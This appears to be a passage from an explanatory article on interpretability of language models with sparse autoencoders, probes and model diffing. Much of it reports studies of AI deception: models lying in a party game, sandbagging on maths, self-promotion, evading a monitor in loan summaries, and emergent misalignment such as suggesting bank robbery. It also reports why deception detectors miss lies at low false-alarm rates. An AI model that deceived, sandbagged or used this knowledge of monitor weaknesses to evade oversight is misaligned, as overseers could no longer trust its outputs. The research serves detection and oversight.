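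A single feature can also mix several concepts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. One feature in a dictionary of 4,096 entries was active on texts about mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The three topics had separate features in a dictionary of 131,072 entries.

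Whether larger dictionaries also prevent absorption depends on how many features they can use at once. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in dictionaries that were larger and used fewer features at once. Peng and colleagues let their largest dictionaries use more features per text, and some general features that had disappeared returned. For example, in the smallest dictionary, a feature for words starting with "a" was active on 96% of those starting with "ab". The closest feature was active on only 24% of them at 2,048 entries, but on 95% at 131,072. This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features at once as the largest, so too strict a limit on active features may cause much of the absorption.

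### Days of the week on a circle

Sometimes no single feature can represent a concept, however good the dictionary is. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and another language model, Mistral 7B, arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day $k$ has the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

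The first coordinate is 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. A feature that measured only this coordinate would be strongly active on Monday and moderately active on the days either side. "Monday" would be a poor label for this feature, and even a better label would not show that the days lie on a circle.

Engels and colleagues call a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift separates it into simpler parts that are either statistically independent, like latitude and longitude, or never active together, like dog breeds. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are neither, since the first leaves at most two possible values for the second.

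Engels and colleagues searched GPT-2 for irreducible structures without starting from a list of concepts. They grouped dictionary features with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed together. Of the 1,000 groups, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combined measure of irreducibility. The researchers don't know whether other high-ranking groups have meanings they failed to recognise.

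They also tested whether models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They moved the activations to another day's point on the circle and replaced everything else in the layer with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a question about the other day.

Researchers can still read more into a circle than the evidence supports. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, and suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that times of day moved the activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar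 shifts.

Gupta and colleagues then moved the activations up to halfway towards a neighbouring day and checked what time the model predicted for events such as a train's departure. The prediction changed by about a minute at most. Moving the activations equally far in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that researchers added the curve between them. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not hold for continuous concepts such as colour.

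### The part that no feature covers

All the features in a dictionary together still leave an error $e$ in the reconstruction:

$$h = Dz + e.$$

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error belongs to no feature, so a count of labelled and unlabelled features ignores it. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that linear functions of the activations could typically predict about half of this error and over 90% of the variation in its size, so it is not pure noise. Large dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

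The part of the autoencoder's error that a linear function could not predict stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, at least in middle layers with a fixed level of sparsity. This part was harder for a new autoencoder to reconstruct than the predictable part, and the resulting features were harder to interpret. Leaving it out still made the language model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to the size of the part omitted. So a researcher who correctly labelled every feature in the dictionary would still miss something that affects the model's output.

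Researchers may also mistake useful features for noise. In a sparse autoencoder, a dense feature, meaning one that is active on a large share of tokens, looks like a training fault. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions these features covered and trained new autoencoders on what was left. The removal suppressed the formation of new dense features, which should have formed anyway if the training method produced them regardless of the data.

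Some of these features tracked a token's position in the text, while others were linked to parts of speech or to how uncertain the model was about the next word. None of them would match anything on a list of topics. Their strongest examples might also look random, since any word can appear at a given position.

### Do the same features come back?

A more general test for noise is to train the dictionary again and see which features return. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the data and its order the same and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the dictionary and the encoder. Peng and colleagues instead changed the dictionary's size or its training text,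 and in their main test compared only the dictionary directions.

| Study | What changed | Dictionary size | Features that returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia (160 million weights) | Random seed | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 (8 billion weights) | Random seed | 131,072 | 30% |
| Peng and colleagues, two embedding models | Size, up to 131,072 | 4,096 | 69% and 73%, in every larger dictionary |
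| Peng and colleagues, same models | Training text | 16,384 | 26–59% |

Across nine dictionaries trained on the Pythia model with different random seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's features appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model uses. TopK autoencoders, which had recovered the largest number of known directions in artificial data, were less stable across seeds than standard ones.

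Peng and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from a mathematical theory. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed set, and prove that a good enough dictionary with $m$ entries will recover any atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m).$$

Here $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer atoms qualify. Common features should therefore reappear in every larger dictionary, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. For comparison, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, and at most 15% of those directions reappeared when the text changed.

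The two sets of results are mostly compatible. About 2,900 features returned in every larger dictionary. That is only 2% of a dictionary with 131,072 entries, so most of the features could still change with the seed. Paulo and Belrose also found that smaller dictionaries shared a larger proportion of their features, and that the most frequently active features tended to return while the rarest did not.

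Frequency doesn't fully explain which features reappear, however, because many fairly common features in their dictionaries did not. The theory also assumes that atoms exist, and other theories might predict the same overlap. A more direct test would be to retrain Peng and colleagues' dictionaries with several seeds at each size. If the theory is right, the number of shared features should keep rising as dictionaries grow, even if those features make up a smaller fraction of each dictionary.

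If an unlabelled feature reappears when a dictionary is retrained with a new seed, that is good evidence that it isn't an accident of the starting weights, but it doesn't show that the feature is one of the model's own units. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so a feature for "starts with S, except 'short'" could reappear each time. A feature for a single word could also reappear in dictionaries trained on a random network.

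A feature may be meaningful even if it doesn't reappear in a second dictionary. One of Paulo and Belrose's features was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 in detection. The feature paired with it in the second dictionary had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in other languages.

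## What a "deception feature" shows and does not show

The label that developers would most like to rely on is "deception", but it is ambiguous. A feature that carries it might respond to any of three things:

1. Text about deception, such as a news article on a fraud trial.
2. False statements, whoever makes them and for whatever reason.
3. The model's own intention to mislead someone.

Many lies involve all three, so researchers need cases in which only one is present.

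| Test case | Feature for text about deception | Feature for false statements | Feature for intention to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model accurately summarises a fraud trial | active | inactive | inactive |
| A teacher asks for a wrong quiz answer, and the model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney" | inactive | active | inactive |
| The model is selling a used car. It truthfully tells a buyer that a mechanic inspected the car last week, but leaves out that the car failed | inactive | inactive | active |

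A false statement is also different from a statement the model believes to be false. A model that thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken, but it isn't lying when it says so. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates the two by first recording the model's own answer to a multiple-choice question, say A. The user then suggests an answer and the model agrees. The example is deceptive if the user suggested D and honest if the user suggested A. Because the model agrees in both cases, a feature that only tracks agreement can't distinguish them.

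### Lying in a party game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether features labeled as related to deception respond when a model lies. They adapted Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The model reads a transcript of five invented rounds and learns that it is the Fascist Leader and will win if the other players elect it president. Two players then ask which side it is on. The rules forbid lying but state that nobody enforces this. The model can admit its role and probably lose, or it can lie by claiming to be a Liberal.

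All 38 models lied at least once, though Grok 3 did so in only 2 of 10 trials. DeLeeuw and colleagues prompted the models to play "ruthlessly to win", and they accept that the results don't show that models lie spontaneously.

They then looked at a public dictionary of about 16,000 features for Google's Gemma 2, with labels written by a language model. Four features stayed inactive during most of the lies. Their labels were "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" responded reliably.

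Labels like these usually come from passages of ordinary text, so they most likely describe topics. The sentence "I am a Liberal" is not about misinformation, even when it is a lie, so a feature for news about misinformation should be inactive on it. That inactivity would not show that the label is wrong. But the game's rules discuss deception, so a feature for that topic should have been active there. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers measured activity on the rules or only on the model's speech, so the features' inactivity could also mean that the labels were poor.

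The secrecy feature also can't be treated as a lie detector without a comparison. The game is about secret roles, so the feature might be just as active when a model truthfully says it is a Liberal. The paper doesn't report any games in which a model does this.

The paper also doesn't report how many transcripts the researchers checked. A feature that is inactive in all ten lies checked could still be active in as many as one in four lies overall. The paper names only five features, so others in the dictionary might track lying under labels that don't mention it.

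In the steering experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues used a dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B to suppress and amplify over 100 hand-picked features related to deception, identity and secrecy. The model almost always kept lying, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas. Suppressing three features at once sometimes prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's writing. Amplifying "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts that it otherwise answered honestly, so at least one labelled feature had some influence.

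A feature may be useful for detecting deception even if steering with it fails. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception doesn't guarantee being able to control it.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels and compared overall feature activity on 149 prompts about insider trading. The activity separated replies in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may simply reflect that one group of replies contained trades.

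### Searching for truth without labels

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to look for truth by training a probe without labels for which statements are true. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues explain the method in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) and argue that it doesn't do what its inventors hoped.

The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). It subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises

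$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second term penalizes the probe for outputting 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to fit this pattern, but Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can fit it perfectly. In one of their experiments, the question was whether a film review was positive. They added a sentence to each prompt giving a randomly chosen opinion from someone called Alice. The table shows the probabilities that two possible probes would give to the answers "positive" and "negative".

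| Review | Alice's opinion | Probe for the review | Probe for Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| positive | negative | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| negative | positive | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| negative | negative | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

The two numbers in every pair add up to one, and the smaller is always zero, so both probes have a loss of zero. But the probe for Alice's opinion is right about the review only half the time.

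On Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, contrast-consistent search and two simpler unsupervised methods mostly learned to predict Alice's opinion. When the researchers instead randomly ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes predicted the random word perfectly. Probes trained with the correct answers still worked well, so the activations contained the review's sentiment, but the unsupervised methods had found whichever contrast was most prominent.

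Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt.

The proof shows that misleading probes exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. The Alice prompt was also unusually forceful because it included the claim that everyone copies Alice's answers, and the method did well on ordinary prompts. Burns suggested that a model might have only a few truth-like features, which researchers could check one by one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text.

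### Probes for the intention to deceive

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe meant to detect intention. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then insert the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. The probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction the model was given. The researchers leave out the last five tokens of the statement, so the probe has to classify text such as "The blue whale is the...", which is not yet true or false.

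This prevents the probe from relying on falsehood, but the probe could still rely on topic, because only one of the instructions contains the word "deceptive". A useful control would be an instruction to pretend to be an honest person who studies deceptive people. Natarajan and colleagues note that these probes often raise false alarms on fiction and role-play.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in how the published code set the threshold. Correcting it lowered detection on a set of role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, only about 7% of the replies flagged by the corrected probe would be deceptive.

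Many papers report the AUROC, which is how often a probe ranks a random deceptive reply above a random honest one (guessing gives 0.5). A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at the low false-alarm rates that a monitor needs. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%.

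*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. In the lies it tested, Llama 3.3 70B denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knew. One probe had an AUROC of 0.936 but caught none of the 139 lies, because its threshold had been set using ordinary conversations. Suppose honest answers to the hazardous questions score about 1, lies score about 2, and the top 1% of ordinary replies score above 3. The probe ranks the lies above the honest answers, but a threshold of 3 misses every lie.

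Al Zami and colleagues also compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies in which Llama had written exactly the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They tested directions made by subtracting the average activations of honest role-play characters from those of deceptive ones. Three of these directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72 on these replies, which is within the range of random directions (upper limit 0.73). On the full set of replies, the direction based on characters who hide their knowledge flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials, so it was mainly detecting the words of a denial.

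They had more success with a direction for knowledge. To find it, they took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, added the same scripted denial to each, and compared the activations. This direction scored 0.79 on the identical replies. The same method worked on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but failed on Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. Since the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, the direction may partly reflect the kind of question.

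One of the role-play directions that couldn't separate identical replies still changed the model's behaviour. When Al Zami and colleagues added it in 27 scenarios where the model had a reason to hide something, the average disclosure score (where 1 means full disclosure) fell from 0.48 to 0.20. They think the direction may have worked by making the model speak like the deceptive characters.

Deception may also involve no single intention that a probe could detect. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested them on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single alternative had 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.80, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose after seeing the scores. On one dataset the standard probe scored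 0.37, so it usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

Lies are even harder to detect in models that have learned to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest replies that a detector classifies correctly. For the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill's method, the median fell from 0.85 on models instructed to lie to 0.52 on models trained to lie, barely above chance. A language model that read the trained models' written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

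### Why certain examples of deception are rare

All these detection rates depend on knowing which replies are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples they need. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to achieve something by creating a false belief.

Some apparent deception may be a habit. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been planning to fool the monitor, or it might just have acquired a habit. One test would be to tell the model that the monitor is gone and see whether it changes its approach.

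In other cases, the model may be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, a common honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about snapping to attention. When researchers asked it who would write such prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher would. If the model was playing a part, its false statements weren't attempts to deceive, just as an actor's lines aren't. The same doubt applies to *The Secret Agenda*, where every other player is invented, so even a perfect detector of deceptive intent might have detected nothing.

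A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen might then be an honest mistake.

When a model writes out a plan to deceive, there is little doubt that it is trying to deceive. But a detector tested only on such cases may fail when a model doesn't write its plan down. Cooney and colleagues also point out that to prove a reply is a lie, researchers have to establish what the model believes, which is already a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can already expose.

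Smith and colleagues accept that detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently demonstrate this. They think agents may provide clearer examples, because an agent's actions can contradict what it says.

### When the detector stays silent

An inactive deception feature can be as misleading as an active one. How much its inactivity should reassure us depends on how often the feature would be active if the model were deceiving.

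Suppose there is a 10% chance that a reply is deceptive. If a detector catches 73.2% of deceptive replies and has a false-alarm rate of 1%, a reply it doesn't flag has about a 3% chance of being deceptive. A detector with the same false-alarm rate but a balanced accuracy of 0.52 catches only 5% of deceptive replies, so a reply it doesn't flag still has a 9.6% chance of being deceptive.

Developers would need to know how often the feature detects the kind of deception they fear, but they don't, because they lack reliable examples of it. Instances of deception may also share no common signal. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program might have no internal feature for discovered attacks, because each one results from its search for good moves. They don't think language models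 work exactly this way, but a model could similarly mislead people without any feature that is active every time.

### An aim of the model's own

Labels for goals are similarly ambiguous. A feature labelled "self-promotion" might respond to text about advertising, to a person's wish to promote themselves, or to the model's own aim of promoting itself.

One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained calls itself PRISM-4 and subtly presents itself as better than other AI models. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active whenever the model does this. She first has to check that the feature stays inactive when the model summarises an article about advertising or describes a salesperson's ambitions. The feature should also be active when the model has a chance to promote itself, even if nobody has mentioned promotion. Suppressing the feature should make the model's comparisons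 fairer on tasks unlike those used to find it.

The model might still have only a habit of praising the name "PRISM-4". To test this, the researcher could tell the model that it has a new name and that PRISM-4 is a competitor. If it aims to promote itself, it should start to favour the new name, but if it has only learned to praise "PRISM-4", it should keep doing so. She would also have to check that the model treated the new name as its own, since otherwise the result would be weak evidence about its aim.

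Asking the model directly is less reliable. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to Llama 3.3 70B, and it answered that it had a hidden objective, although nobody had trained it to have one. They also questioned a version trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. That version answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective", no when asked if it had a "secret objective", and yes when asked if it had a secret objective to take over the world.

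Behaviour in new situations is better evidence. Cooney and colleagues trained models to deliberately underperform on mathematics questions in English. On questions unlike those in training, such as a puzzle that disguised the mathematics in words, underperforming came up in the models' reasoning 94% of the time on average. This suggests that the models had learned more than a response to familiar questions, but it doesn't show which internal feature, if any, represents the aim of underperforming.

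Smith and colleagues explain why goals are hard to establish. Observers can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they can assume it wants food or safety. With a language model, they are unsure of both its beliefs and its goals, and several combinations of the two may explain the same action. If a model recommends a bad product, it might want to mislead the buyer, or it might believe the product is good. A feature labelled "wants to mislead" would help decide between these explanations only if researchers had already tested it in cases where they knew what the model believed.

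## Comparing models to find changes nobody listed

A researcher who looks for a deception feature has chosen the concept before she starts. She could instead ask an open question, such as what changed when a developer retrained a model, and draw the concept from what she finds. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this kind of open search is what sparse autoencoders are good for.

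### Known and unknown concepts

Their argument starts from some disappointing results for sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues found that on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers that used an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the model's activations directly. This held even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected them better than an autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) also worked better than steering with a dictionary feature for making a model write about a chosen concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

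In all these tasks, the researcher supplies the concept. Peng and colleagues think autoencoders do worse than probes and prompts here for two simple reasons. An autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so a probe on the activations has an advantage. Developers also train models to follow instructions, so prompting is a good way to make a model mention the Golden Gate Bridge.

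In other tasks, the researcher is looking for the concept itself, such as what makes people click on a headline. She can't test every possibility, and a probe only tests for a concept she has already chosen. A dictionary gives her a long but finite list of fairly precise candidates, and she keeps the ones that predict clicks. When Movva and colleagues did this, more of their hypotheses were statistically significant than with other methods, and raters found them more helpful. The concept may be familiar, such as surprise, and is "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher couldn't have said beforehand that it was the answer.

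A discovered feature still needs a label and a comparison with chance, because somebody has to name it after seeing its examples, and a search through thousands of features always puts something at the top. Peng and colleagues argue that researchers can check the result without the feature, so an unreliable feature does little harm. If the label is "protests", they can mark which new headlines mention protests and count the clicks.

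This answer works well for headlines but less well for a label such as "intends to mislead", because nobody can reliably mark the replies that label applies to. Monitoring for deception also has a known concept, so by this argument a dictionary feature is probably not the best monitor. It might still help find a misbehaviour nobody had thought to monitor.

### Ranking first, naming afterwards

Model diffing applies this idea to two versions of a model, usually before and after fine-tuning. With a sparse autoencoder, it works as follows:

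1. Run both versions on the same inputs and record the strength of every feature.
2. Subtract each feature's average strength before fine-tuning from its average strength afterwards:

$$\Delta_i = \bar z_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar z_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

3. Rank the features by this change.
4. Steer with the features near the top to see which ones affect the behaviour in question.
5. Read the examples that activate those features, and only then write labels.

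A feature's rank depends on its numbers, so a researcher who expects to find "deception" can't move it up the list. Her expectations can still influence which inputs she chooses and how she words the labels.

A large change in a feature may reflect the topic of the training data rather than misbehaviour. If a developer fine-tunes a model on bad advice about cars, features for engines will probably become more active. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field. Suppose a feature for engines rises by 0.30 in both models, while a feature for malice rises by 0.25 in the misaligned model and 0.01 in the other. The differences are 0 and 0.24, so only the malice feature stands out.

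### OpenAI's persona features

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

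The researchers used 44 questions that tend to bring out misaligned answers to compare the model's feature activations before and after fine-tuning. They averaged the changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

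The strongest of the ten had ranked tenth by change. The texts that activated it most were mainly quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the fields the researchers examined.

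The researchers selected the ten features for causing misalignment in the original GPT-4o, so the fact that all ten do is weaker evidence than the suppression results, which come from a different intervention on other models. The ten features ranked between 10th and 573rd by size of change, so size alone was a poor guide to which features mattered.

Six of the other nine features involved sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice or descriptions of what not to do. A researcher listing concepts related to malice would probably not have included these, which supports searching without a list. The "toxic persona" label is more specific than "bad behaviour", because steering with that feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors.

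The feature could also give an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared in that test only when between 25% and 75% of the data was bad.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, had questions that elicited it, and compared models that were only a brief period of training apart. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. But choosing among those 100 by steering would still require knowing which behaviour to look for.

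Another concern is that the persona might only describe a misaligned model without explaining how it became misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting persona directions before any misaligned training and comparing them with matched random directions. This design is stronger because the later misbehaviour can't influence which directions the researchers choose.

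### Crosscoders and concepts that only look new

An autoencoder trained on the original model may have no entry for a concept that fine-tuning adds. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Each feature has a single strength $z_i$ but two directions, one for each model:

$$h^{\text{base}} \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} \qquad h^{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_i z_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}}$$

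Here "base" and "chat" are the model before and after it is trained to hold conversations. A feature whose base direction has shrunk to length zero contributes nothing to the base model, which researchers had taken as a sign that chat training created the concept.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this inference often fails. The standard crosscoder adds a penalty for each active feature:

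$$\lambda\, z_i \left(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{chat}} \rVert\right)$$

The penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways. One is complete shrinkage, where it removes a weak contribution. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activations and 0.08 to the base model's, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The penalty reduces each contribution by 0.1 and sets any contribution smaller than 0.1 to zero, so the crosscoder keeps 0.9 for the chat model and nothing for the base model.

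In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept that both models share into two features, one for each model. Suppose both models represent "blue" equally strongly. One shared feature with a length of 1 in each model adds a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, in units of $\lambda z_i$. Two separate features also add a total penalty of 2 and reproduce the activations just as well, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. The separate features make it look as if chat training removed one concept and added another. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in a crosscoder for Gemma 2.

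To detect these errors, they took each supposedly new feature and calculated which multiple $\beta$ of its contribution to the chat model best fitted each model's activations. The ratio $\beta^{\text{base}}/\beta^{\text{chat}}$ should be near 0 for a new concept and near 1 for a shared one. They also calculated the ratio separately for the crosscoder's reconstruction, where split concepts appear, and for its error, which contains whatever the penalty removed. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder assigned only to the chat model failed the test.

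They corrected this by dropping the penalty and limiting how many features can be active at once. Splitting "blue" into two features then counts as two toward the limit instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in the corrected crosscoder passed the test. One was strongly active on "When were you scared?" (57.1) but much less active on "When are people scared?" (15.7), which suggests that it responds to questions about the model's own experiences rather than to fear in general.

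Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affected the model's output. They added the features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. At the start of a reply, adding the half of the features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most chat-specific closed no more of the gap than the rest.

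The standard crosscoder's features fell neatly into base-only, shared and chat-only groups. This pattern came largely from the penalty, but someone who expected chat training to create new concepts could easily have taken it as confirmation.

Researchers can also use crosscoders to compare models from different developers. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the dictionary for each model. They found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen, a Chinese model, and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected from their labels.

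The reserved parts will contain features even if the two models have no real differences. On artificial data, the method recovered more of the concepts that belonged to only one model, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because they think missing a dangerous feature is worse than flagging a harmless one. A useful control would be to run the method on two models that differ only in their random seed and count how many "exclusive" features it reports.

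### Reading the outputs instead

A discovery made with features should also be compared with what someone could learn by reading the two models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of models 1,000 real user prompts. In one method, they had a language model describe the differences between the answers. In the other, they processed the answers with an autoencoder on a separate model and labelled the features whose activity differed most. They then tested the hypotheses from both methods on 500 new prompts.

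The two methods were about equally accurate. In the language model's description, one version gave harmful advice, while in the autoencoder method's description, the same version used more connecting words in sentences encouraging harm. Both descriptions may be true, but the first is much more useful.

Both methods missed a planted assumption that the user was female, because it almost never affected the answers to these prompts. They instead reported side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter replies. The autoencoder in this study was given only the answers, so the result doesn't show whether comparing the models' own activations would have revealed the assumption. Kempf and colleagues think it plausibly could have.

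### Are the test models too easy?

Researchers test whether a method can reveal a hidden behaviour by deliberately training one into a model, which they call a model organism. But this training may leave traces that a naturally occurring behaviour would not.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 of these models. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web passages and averaged the difference in activations at the first five tokens. The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the differences revealed its subject. For example, when they used the difference to steer a model trained on false facts about baking, it answered a request for a joke with text about cake.

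An AI agent that saw these results and could send the models five prompts identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. But ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Success on narrowly trained models may therefore be weak evidence that the method can find behaviours that arise during normal training. The researchers suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, and found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of them.

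Mixing in unrelated data isn't a reliable remedy, however. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) built 61 models covering three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. It used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. In eight comparisons, mixing made the quirk harder to read from the activations twice, easier twice, and made little difference four times.

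Distillation had a clearer effect. A tool that describes activations in words identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly, but only 16.3% of the time when a second model learned it from the first one's answers. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

Training can also make a test unrealistically hard. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models and found that hidden quirks were easier to read in the ones that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). This suggests that a badly damaged model is a poor test even when its quirk is hard to find, though the correlation doesn't prove that lost knowledge caused the difficulty.

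### Auditing games

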